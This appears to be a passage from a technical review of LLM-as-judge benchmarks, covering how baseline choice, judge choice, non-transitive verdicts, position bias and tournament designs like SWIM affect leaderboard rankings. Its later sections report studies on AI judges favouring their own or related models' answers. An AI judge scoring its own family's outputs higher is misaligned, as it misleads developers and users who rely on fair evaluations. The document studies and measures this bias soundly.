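Changing the baseline can change a leaderboard's ranking even when the judge stays the same, because every score depends on the baseline's answers. To measure this effect, researchers keep the prompts, answers and judge fixed and use each model in turn as the baseline. Xu and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval in 2025, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues did it with Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 in 2026. Both teams found that the ranking depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent verdicts, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute it mostly to comparisons that don't help to tell models apart.

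### Twenty baselines on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues chose 20 models from AlpacaEval's leaderboard, ranging from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4o, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair on the benchmark's prompts. It judged each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four results. This produced a 20-by-20 table of win rates, in which each column is a complete leaderboard with a different baseline.

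Only four of the 20 models (20%) had the same rank with every baseline. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of the rankings. Exact rank is a strict standard, though, because when two neighbours swap places, both count as changed. If the other 39%, about eight models, changed rank through four such swaps, the two rankings would still have a Kendall correlation of 0.96. Some swaps would also occur with a perfectly transitive judge, since sampling error can reverse the order of nearly equal models.

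Xu and colleagues give an example of inconsistent win rates. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo would lead GPT-4o by 33 Elo points, even though the two tie when compared directly.

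Chance could account for this discrepancy. If the three win rates came from independent wins and losses on 805 prompts, it would be about 1.5 standard errors. The real standard error is probably smaller, because the judge outputs probabilities and the three comparisons share the same answers.

The table contains no outright cycles. Whenever the judge preferred model A to B overall and B to C, it also preferred A to C.

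### Non-transitive verdicts on single prompts

Cycles can still occur on individual prompts and disappear in the average. Xu and colleagues looked for these cycles in sets of three models, using two measures.

One measure is the number of non-transitive prompts. A probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, and anything outside that range counts as a win or a loss. A prompt is non-transitive if the three outcomes don't fit any single ordering of the answers, with ties allowed. This includes cycles and cases where A beats B, B beats C, and A only ties with C.

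The count can be too strict. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.52, B to C with 0.52 and A to C with 0.54. These probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, but the count treats them as two ties and a win, and therefore as non-transitive.

The other measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, doesn't need a cut-off. It uses two of the three probabilities to predict the third with the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, if the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.6, it should prefer A to B with probability 0.73. The measure compares this prediction with the judge's actual probability using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. It does the same for the other two pairs and averages the three results. If A should beat C, a judge that gives A a probability of 0.49 gets a much lower deviation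 than one that gives A 0, although both add one case to the count.

The table shows the results for four trios of models, with each model's win rate on AlpacaEval's leaderboard in brackets.

| Models | GPT-4 Turbo: non-transitive prompts | The same, without the tie range | GPT-4 Turbo: deviation | GPT-3.5 Turbo: non-transitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5 72B (26.5%), Mistral 7B (14.7%) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.112 | 21.4% |
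| Yi 34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5 72B (26.5%), Mistral 7B (14.7%) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5 72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.134 | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 of March 2023 (22.1%) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 0.143 | 20.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent on the last trio, whose models are all close in strength. Across all possible trios of the 20 models, both measures also peaked where the win rates were closest. A small bias can decide the verdict when two answers are about equally good, but not when one is clearly better, because the judge's probability is then near 0 or 1. In close comparisons, the bias may also push in different directions across the three pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs of similar answers, as in rock–paper–scissors.

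Most of these cases involve near-ties. Without the tie range, GPT-4 Turbo was non-transitive on fewer than 3% of prompts even for the most similar trio, which helps explain why the averages contained no cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo's much higher counts also fall, to 2% of prompts or less, without the tie range. Its preferences changed so often with the order of the answers that the average over both orders was frequently close to 0.5.

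### The part played by position bias

For the most similar trio, Xu and colleagues split the 805 prompts by whether position bias had affected GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. On 217 prompts, the judge preferred the same answer in both orders in all three comparisons, and only one of these prompts was non-transitive. Of the other 588, where swapping the answers reversed at least one preference, 67 (11%) were non-transitive.

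Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but is not the only cause, because some non-transitive cases occur on prompts where the order of the answers made no difference. For this trio, their evidence for another cause is a single prompt. The evidence that position bias contributes is also weaker than it appears, because when two answers are similar in quality, the judge is both more sensitive to their order and more likely to be non-transitive. The two problems would therefore occur together even if neither caused the other.

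A better test keeps the answers fixed and changes how the benchmark handles their order. Averaging over both orders instead of using a single random one reduced GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the most similar trio. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's non-transitive cases became slightly more common.

Xu and colleagues then recalculated the table of win rates using one randomly chosen result from the four stored for each comparison. This time a cycle appeared between whole models: Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. They repeated the random selection 50 times, and the deviation between whole models was on average about a third higher than with all four results. AlpacaEval uses one random order, so its published scores are closer to this version of the table.

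Reducing position bias doesn't always reduce non-transitivity. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing, the number of prompts unaffected by answer order rose from 217 to 301, but the number of non-transitive prompts also rose, from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist for each prompt, without asking for an explanation, lowered the number of non-transitive prompts only slightly, from 68 to 64. Asking for an explanation and also allowing ties resulted in 144 non-transitive prompts.

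### Twenty-two baselines on Arena-Hard-Auto

Both judges in the AlpacaEval experiment date from 2023. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used five newer ones: DeepSeek-V3, two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each judge compared every pair of 22 chatbots on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0. The 231 pairs produced 173,250 verdicts per judge and 866,250 in total.

For each judge, the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts to get a round-robin ranking. They then used each chatbot in turn as the baseline, ranked the chatbots using only the comparisons with that baseline, and calculated the Kendall correlation between that ranking and the round-robin ranking.

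| Judge | Best baseline | Average of 22 baselines | o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 (four models tied) | 0.884 | 0.662 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 (GPT-4.5) | 0.873 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 (GPT-4.5) | 0.902 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 (o1 and o3-mini) | 0.904 | 0.818 |

(A summary table in the same paper gives slightly different best values for every judge except Qwen3 235B, and different worst values for all five.)

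With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked open model from Google, ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the round-robin ranking. The ranking based on o3, OpenAI's reasoning model and the strongest of the 22, ordered 21 pairs differently. Both counts slightly understate the disagreement, because the 21 pairings with each baseline are also part of the round robin.

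Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted the correlation against the baseline's rank and got an inverted U, with low values for the strongest and weakest baselines and high values in between. The evidence is clearest for strong baselines, since o3 was the worst baseline with all five judges. When Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models in DeepSeek-V3's ranking, was the baseline, the correlation was 0.827 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, but 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B and 0.905 with GPT-OSS 20B.

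Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and found a similar curve with a much deeper drop at the weak end. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best baselines at 0.964, and Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023, was the worst at 0.600. The next worst, at 0.782, was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the same model AlpacaEval 2 uses as its official baseline.

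Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0's official baseline for hard prompts, o3-mini, did much better. When it was the baseline for all 750 prompts, the correlation for these 22 models was between 0.853 and 0.965, depending on the judge.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, had earlier found signs that strong baselines work badly. They used each of 18 models as the baseline and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. For most of the strong judges, agreement with Arena fell steadily as the baseline got stronger. Agreement did not also drop for the weakest baselines, perhaps because they picked models that ranked highly on Arena, so none was very weak.

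### Why extreme baselines waste comparisons

A very strong or very weak baseline leaves few informative prompts, meaning prompts on which two models get different verdicts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the o3 baseline beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When Llama 4 Maverick was the baseline, most models beat it on most prompts. With Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, the prompts were spread much more evenly between those where few models beat it and those where many did.

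Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the share of informative prompts for each baseline, averaged over all pairs of models. It was 45% for o3, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. The best baseline, o3-mini, reached 61%, which still left 39% of the comparisons uninformative.

The measure counts a slight loss and a clear loss as different verdicts, which helps explain why the figure for o3 is as high as 45% even though it beat all the other models on two-thirds of the prompts. The Bradley–Terry rankings in this study ignore that distinction and record each verdict only as a win, a tie or a loss, so 45% overstates how informative o3 was as a baseline for them.

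Baselines with more informative prompts generally gave rankings closer to the round robin. Across the 22 baselines, the share of informative prompts explains 59% of the variance in the correlations. However, most of this relationship comes from five baselines with shares below 54%. Among the other 17, whose shares range from 56% to 61%, the same calculation on the published figures gives only about 6%. The share is therefore good for identifying bad baselines but of little use for choosing among the rest. For example, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same share but correlations of 0.844 and 0.957.

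### Whether the two explanations conflict

A baseline that wastes comparisons makes the ranking noisy, and adding prompts makes it more accurate, but if the judge is systematically inconsistent, more prompts only make a wrong ranking look more certain. A benchmark can have both problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges can violate transitivity on single prompts and assume that transitivity holds well enough on average. The AlpacaEval table supports that assumption because it contains no cycles, at least when the judge sees each pair in both orders.

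The two explanations imply opposite choices of baseline. Judges are least consistent when models are close in strength, which favors a baseline far from the models under test, but a distant baseline wastes the most comparisons. The Arena-Hard-Auto experiment captures both effects for its 22 models, because its correlations are based on actual verdicts. Middle-ranked baselines performed better, so avoiding wasted comparisons mattered more for those models than avoiding inconsistent verdicts.

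Wasted comparisons may not explain the whole effect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 50 to 750 and measured agreement with human voters. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average baseline reached the round robin's level of agreement at around 600 prompts, while o3 as the baseline stayed far below it. So many comparisons with o3 may be wasted that 750 prompts are still too few. Alternatively, a very strong baseline may reward different abilities, as in the earlier example of models with separate skills in coding and writing. In that case the ranking would stay different with any number of prompts, even if every verdict were correct. Ranking the models separately on coding, mathematics and creative writing would help to distinguish these explanations.

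Position bias could also have contributed. The total of 866,250 verdicts works out to one per pair on each prompt, so the researchers didn't average over both orders. In the AlpacaEval experiment, using a single random order increased inconsistency between whole models.

### Choosing a better single baseline

The remedy that takes the least effort is to keep the design and replace a very strong or very weak baseline with one from the middle of the ranking. Once in place, the new baseline requires no more verdicts than the old one. Developers who don't yet have a ranking can use a similar leaderboard to rule out the strongest and weakest candidates.

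Evaluators can also screen candidate baselines on a few prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked 10 prompts and between 3 and 22 models at random, and estimated each baseline's share of informative prompts from that sample. With three models, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the shares from the full benchmark, and the correlation stayed above 0.86 for all larger numbers of models. The least informative baselines always landed in the bottom three, so ten prompts are enough to reject a baseline like o3, though not to find the single best one. Screening 22 candidates against three models on 10 prompts takes at most 660 verdicts, while scoring 21 models against one baseline on all 750 prompts takes 15,750.

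A baseline that suits one group of models may be far too strong for another. Lushtaku and colleagues tested eight small open models with both versions of Arena-Hard-Auto, using Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge.

| Model | v0.1 (baseline: GPT-4 of March 2023) | v2.0 (baselines: o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 81% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 53% | 15% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 51% | 13% |
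| SmolLM3 3B | 24% | 4% |
| Tiny Aya Global | 20% | 2% |
| Apertus 8B | 13% | 2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 7% | 1% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1% | 0% |

The last five models span 23 points in version 0.1 but only 4 in version 2.0. The newer prompts may also be harder, so the change of baseline may not explain all of the difference. But a developer of small models would learn more from the older version. As models improve, scores in version 2.0 will bunch together at the top of the scale instead, because o3-mini, a middling model in 2025, will become an easy opponent.

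Replacing the baseline makes new scores impossible to compare with old ones. A leaderboard has to re-evaluate all its existing models against the new baseline, and readers can't compare a new score with one from an older paper.

### Several baselines and round-robin rankings

Using several baselines makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with one random baseline and added more until all 22 models served as baselines, which gives the round-robin ranking. They repeated this with 40 random orders. The average correlation with the round robin rose with every addition, and the spread between different sets of baselines shrank. But a single random baseline already had an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for o3. Extra baselines could therefore raise that average by at most 0.08, less than a developer would gain by replacing o3 with a random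 model.

WildBench uses three baselines, which helps to measure weak models but triples the number of verdicts. For any given model, some of those verdicts will be against a baseline that is far too strong or too weak.

Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the baseline with a full round robin, in which every model faces every other model, so no single opponent can distort the ranking. The Bradley–Terry model then combines the results. After length control, their ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.863 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.821 for AlpacaEval's usual ranking. With 20 models, that means 13 pairs are ordered differently than in Chatbot Arena, instead of 17.

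That is a small gain for ten times as many pairings. Gao and colleagues found that a round robin often brought no improvement. With GPT-4o as the judge and Arena-Hard-Auto's first 500 prompts, the Spearman correlation with Arena was 0.95 with a single baseline and 0.94 with a round robin. With Qwen2.5 72B, a weaker judge, the correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.84. They also found that, for a fixed number of verdicts, using more prompts gave better results than comparing more pairs on each prompt.

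A round-robin ranking also depends on which models are in it. If half the models in the pool are good at coding and bad at writing, a model with the same weakness will lose fewer writing comparisons than it would in a more balanced pool. The round robin doesn't remove the judge's biases either. If the judge favours long answers, wordy models will rank too high, however many opponents they face.

### SWIM and other tournaments

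Chess organisers have a similar problem when there are too many players for everyone to play each other. In a Swiss-system tournament, each player faces only a few opponents, whose results so far are similar to their own. Xu and colleagues adapted this system for leaderboards and called it Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM.

The software first compares a new model with a randomly chosen model from the leaderboard on all the prompts. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results, then compares the new model with the one closest to it in strength, leaving out any it has already been compared with. The software refits the strengths and repeats the process after each comparison. On a leaderboard of M models, the new model is compared with about log₂(M) others, as in a binary search, where each step halves the remaining range.

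The table compares how many pairings each design needs. One pairing on AlpacaEval requires 805 verdicts, or 1,610 if the judge evaluates each pair of answers in both orders.

| Design | Pairings to rank 20 models | Pairings to add one more |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 as baseline | 19 | 1 |
| Three of the 20 as baselines | 54 | 3 |
| SWIM | 65 | 5 |
| Round robin | 190 | 20 |

The larger the leaderboard, the more pairings SWIM saves over the round robin. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 120 takes 7 pairings instead of 120. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on random groups of models, with 2,000 trials for each group size and without length control. SWIM and the round robin matched the preferences of Arena's voters almost equally well, and both did better than AlpacaEval's usual ranking at every group size.

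Unlike with a fixed baseline, published scores in SWIM can change whenever a new model joins, because the software re-estimates the strengths of the other models. SWIM also mostly compares similar models, where the judge is least consistent. The results suggest that this did little harm with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, perhaps because each model was still compared with several others.

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used a Swiss-style tournament, with about log₂(n) opponents for each of n models. It took the starting order from scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The models debate each other and a committee of judges picks the winner, so the system's agreement with human voters gives little evidence about the effect of the tournament itself.

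Knockout tournaments need even fewer comparisons, but they give little information about the order of the losers. Seeding reduces the risk that two strong contestants meet early. In *SEAL* (2026), a cheap judge first sorts the models' outputs into tiers, which determine the bracket, and a more careful judge then decides each match. On four established benchmarks of coding, mathematics, knowledge and tool use, the resulting rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings based on all pairs. The correlation was lowest on the mathematics test, where a flat bracket reached 0.57.

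*ArenaRL* (2026) tested tournament formats for ranking eight answers at a time during reinforcement learning. The model trained with a seeded knockout reached an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% for a full round robin. Swiss and double-elimination formats did worse. A round robin among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, while a knockout takes seven plus the seeding. However, training can tolerate ranking errors that a leaderboard can't, because a wrong order among eight answers affects only one small training step.

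Lushtaku and colleagues avoid a fixed baseline by reusing old votes from Chatbot Arena. The new model answers prompts from Arena's visitors, and a judge compares its answers with stored answers from many different models. The software combines these verdicts with the human votes on the other models to estimate an Elo rating. A new model needs about 1,000 verdicts, roughly as many as on AlpacaEval. In a test with 20 models, ratings based on the judge's verdicts differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average. A 54-point gap corresponds to a 58% chance of winning, so the method can place a model approximately but can't reliably order close competitors. It did separate the five small models that had scored 4% or less on Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0, giving them ratings from 357 to 643.

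### Comparisons with a natural baseline

None of these remedies is necessary for comparing one particular pair of models. A developer who changes a training method usually wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. The old version is then the natural baseline, and the new version's win rate against it shows directly whether it is better. Transitivity doesn't matter because the comparison doesn't rely on a third model.

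Don-Yehiya and colleagues found several papers that used an outside baseline where a direct comparison would have been possible. The training experiment by Feuer and colleagues, described earlier, shows how this can lose information. One of their models rose from 4.3 to 12.4 on Arena-Hard-Auto after preference training. At scores that low, both versions must have lost to the baseline on most prompts, and when both losses have the same grade, we can't tell which version gave the better answer. A direct comparison would have used those prompts too.

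Three models don't need an outside baseline either, since comparing every pair takes no more comparisons. For larger groups, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend asking first whether anyone needs a full ranking. A paper might introduce a new method, a cheaper variant and an improved variant. Its authors could compare the new method with the standard one, and each variant with the new method, and report only those win rates. They shouldn't draw conclusions about pairs they didn't compare, such as the cheaper variant and the standard method. If a full ranking is necessary, the researchers advise leaderboards to publish the baseline's share of informative prompts along with the scores.

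## Experiments that change the judge

If a developer scores the same answers against the same baseline with a new judge, any change in the win rates comes from the judge. Researchers have tried this on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, and ran a similar test on stored answers from Chatbot Arena. Several judges ranked chatbots much as human voters did, but the worst judge ordered 15 of 36 pairs of chatbots opposite to the voters.

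### The same answers with different judges

In 2024, Li and colleagues had four models judge 20 chatbots on Arena-Hard-Auto and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's English-language ranking. They also combined the verdicts of the two best judges. The third column below shows the typical distance (the root mean square) between a chatbot's two ranks, calculated from each correlation.

| Judge | Spearman correlation with voters | Typical distance in ranks | Pairs separated |
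|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 2.1 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.952 | 1.8 | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.770 | 3.9 | 83.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.705 | 4.4 | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.965 | 1.5 | 89.5% |

With only 20 chatbots, the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro is probably too small to mean anything, but the drop to Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B is large. Claude 3 Opus was among the strongest chatbots of its time, so skill at answering didn't guarantee agreement with voters. Llama 3 70B separated almost as many pairs of chatbots as Gemini 1.5 Pro despite agreeing less with voters, because a confidence interval reflects how much a judge's verdicts vary, not whether they are right.

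Dubois and colleagues ran a smaller test on AlpacaEval, also in 2024, with three judges and five chatbots. Each row below gives the chatbots' win rates according to one judge.

| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
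| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

(The paper's caption describes these as win rates against the judge, but GPT-4 Turbo has 50% with every judge, so it was evidently the baseline throughout.)

The five chatbots rank in the same order in all three rows. That is a fairly easy test to pass, since they range in ability from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates changed a lot, however. Mistral Large scored 28.2% with one judge and 45.5% with another, so a win rate means little unless the developer names the judge.

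Newer judges can disagree much more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025. Each battle was between two of nine chatbots, with no baseline, and already had one visitor's vote. The judges saw every pair of answers in both orders. The second column shows Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if a judge agrees with the votes only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if it always agrees.

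| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall correlation with voters' ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim had registered a prediction that the median Kendall correlation would be above 0.8, but it was 0.667. The two inexpensive judges at the top agreed with voters more than the larger Claude models did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but the study didn't test this. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

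More verdicts wouldn't have made GPT-6 Luna, the worst judge, reliable. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs of chatbots on which voters had a clear preference and drew random samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair. With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough to pick the voters' favourite reliably on 22 of the pairs. With GPT-6 Luna, even the largest samples didn't reliably pick the favourite on 16 of them.

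### Ranking chatbots and judging single answers

The best judges in that study had a kappa of only about 0.3, yet they ranked the chatbots almost the same way voters did. This is possible because errors on single answers can cancel out when a benchmark averages them.

Suppose chatbot A's answers are better than B's on 55% of prompts. A judge that is wrong on a random 30% of prompts gives A a win rate of 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30, or 52%. A second judge is wrong on only 10% of prompts, but always in B's favour, so it gives A a win rate of 45% and incorrectly ranks B first, despite being more accurate than the first judge.

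*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on this second task. It compared each judge's ranking of 63 chatbots, based on their answers to Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 prompts, with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. The judges were eight reward models (models trained to score answers) and ten general language models. Each language model gave four kinds of judgment: a score from 0 to 100, a grade from "very bad" to "very good", a yes-or-no answer to whether the response was good, and a comparison with a GPT-4 baseline.

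Qwen2.5 72B had the highest Kendall correlation, 0.83, followed by GPT-4o and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, both at 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench, a test of choosing between single answers, weren't always better at ranking chatbots. Gera and colleagues point out that developers tuning reward models to RewardBench could explain part of this mismatch.

The way the judge was asked to evaluate answers mattered nearly as much as which model was the judge. Scores and verbal grades gave rankings significantly closer to the voters' than comparisons with the baseline did, though GPT-4o was a notable exception. This counts against the use of comparisons in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto. MT-Bench's grades had separated few chatbots, but it used 80 easier questions, and averaging grades over 500 hard ones may remove much of that weakness.

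Gera and colleagues also found that some judges exaggerate the differences between chatbots, a tendency they call decisiveness. When voters preferred one chatbot about 80% of the time, its win rate under Llama 3.1 405B's verdicts tended to be above 90%. They compare this to overconfidence, but noisy votes could also explain it. If one vote in five were random, a chatbot that deserved to win 87.5% of the time would win only 80%. Either way, two judges can rank the chatbots in the same order and still produce very different win rates.

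A judge's reliability also depends on the prompts. Norman and colleagues measured how often judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has harder pairs. Most of their 16 judges were less consistent on JudgeBench, three of them by a factor of at least 2.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent.

### How researchers measure self-preference

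Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from other writers'. They then fine-tuned models to improve this ability, and the better a model became at recognizing its own text, the more it favored that text. A judge may therefore still favor its own answers even though the benchmarks hide the chatbots' names.

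The simplest measure of self-preference subtracts the average score a judge gives other models' answers from the average it gives its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own answers 5.78 and other models' answers 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and the others 4.35. These gaps don't prove bias, because fair judges would also produce them if GPT-5.5 wrote better answers than most of its rivals and Grok 4.3 wrote worse ones. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences in answer quality. However, their judges gave scores, and the result may not hold for pairwise verdicts.

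A better measure compares the judge with a reference. If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and human raters pick the same answers 65% of the time, only the extra 5 points could be self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), use "gold judgments" as the reference. They say the higher scores that Qwen2.5 72B gave itself may simply reflect better answers. They also found less self-preference in larger models than in smaller ones, whereas *UDA* (2025) cites earlier work for the view that larger models often show more. A comparison with no reference would tend to give that second result even if the judges were unbiased, since larger models usually write better answers.

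*UDA* uses other judges as the reference. On Arena-Hard data, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than the other judges did. This shows that judges differ widely, but the reference judges are also language models and may share a bias.

Even with a good reference, a judge that scores every chatbot generously can look biased towards itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise earlier studies for assuming that models and people spread their ratings in the same way. In the AlpacaEval table above, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, but it raised the win rates of all four chatbots below the baseline. On the log-odds scale, it raised its own by 0.54 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 0.53. Claude 3 Opus looks more biased towards itself, because it raised its own win rate by 2.9 points compared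 with GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and lowered the other three.

### Evidence that controls for quality

Li and colleagues used Arena's voters as their reference. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the shifts described earlier averaged 0.6 places up for OpenAI's five models and 1.0 places down for Anthropic's four. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge changed the averages to 0.4 places down for OpenAI and 0.5 places up for Anthropic. (The paper prints 0.8 and 0.4 for Anthropic, apparently because it divides by five instead of four.) Li and colleagues conclude that the pair has less self-bias. However, the pair's ranks for these nine models were no closer to the voters' overall. Counting shifts in either direction, the total was 7 places with GPT-4 Turbo alone and 8 with both judges, partly because Claude 2.1 rose by 3.

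Han and Kim did a similar analysis for judges from 2025 and 2026. The table below shows how many points higher or lower each judge scored each company's chatbots than voters did. Differences for the judge's own company are in bold.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **+10.1** | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | **+7.2** | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
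| Claude Haiku 4.5 | **−10.4** | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | **−7.4** | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | **+15.5** | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Flash-Lite has the strongest preference for its own company, Google, at 19.3 points on Han and Kim's measure, which subtracts the average for the other companies. But Haiku, an Anthropic model, has almost the same pattern of preferences. Voters ranked Google's and OpenAI's chatbots in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three, so a decisive judge with no bias toward Google would also produce this pattern.

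Decisiveness can't explain why the Opus and Sonnet judges favoured chatbots that voters ranked last. Voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while both judges put it fourth. This is better evidence that judges prefer chatbots from their own family, but GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's chatbots even more. These chatbots may have had some quality that several judges valued and voters didn't.

All the chatbots in that study were older models, so the judges never compared their own answers. Arena (2026) tested that case and reports that judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people do. At that ratio, if voters chose a model's answer in 40 of 100 battles, the model would choose it in 68. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 battles from 2026, and most also favoured answers from related models. Here too, some of the excess could come from a difference in taste, since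 a model presumably writes the kind of answer it would rate highly, and voters may want something else. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that subjective tasks make it hard to tell harmful self-preference from a correct preference for better answers.

### When the judge and the baseline are related

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, but for the ranking, the judge's relation to the tested chatbots matters more.

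Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds that any answer from its own model family wins. Suppose also that two chatbots are equally good and should each have a 40% win rate, but only one belongs to the judge's family.

| Baseline | Chatbot from the judge's family | Outside chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the judge's family | 40% | 29% | 11 points |
| From another family | 52% | 40% | 12 points |

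The related chatbot's advantage is about the same with either baseline, so choosing a baseline from another company makes the win rates of outside chatbots fairer but doesn't make the ranking fairer. Real biases are unlikely to be this uniform. For example, a judge might recognise its own answers more easily than those of another model from the same company, and AlpacaEval's baseline would then get a larger bonus than other OpenAI models.

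If GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured its own answers, other judges should give the other chatbots higher win rates against it than it gives them. Mistral Large gave all four higher win rates, but Claude 3 Opus gave a higher one only to itself. The AlpacaEval table therefore shows no clear bias towards the baseline.

Some newer benchmarks pair a judge from one company with a baseline from another. For hard prompts, Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 officially uses a Google judge and an OpenAI baseline. According to Lushtaku and colleagues, m-Arena-Hard v2.0, a version in 23 languages, uses GPT-4o as the judge and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the baseline. By the reasoning above, any family bias in the judge would still help Google's chatbots in the first benchmark and OpenAI's in the second.

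### Prompts, rating scales and reasoning effort

Two developers using the same judge model can get different scores if they word its instructions differently. Most of the detailed 2026 evidence on this comes from judges that score or label one answer at a time.

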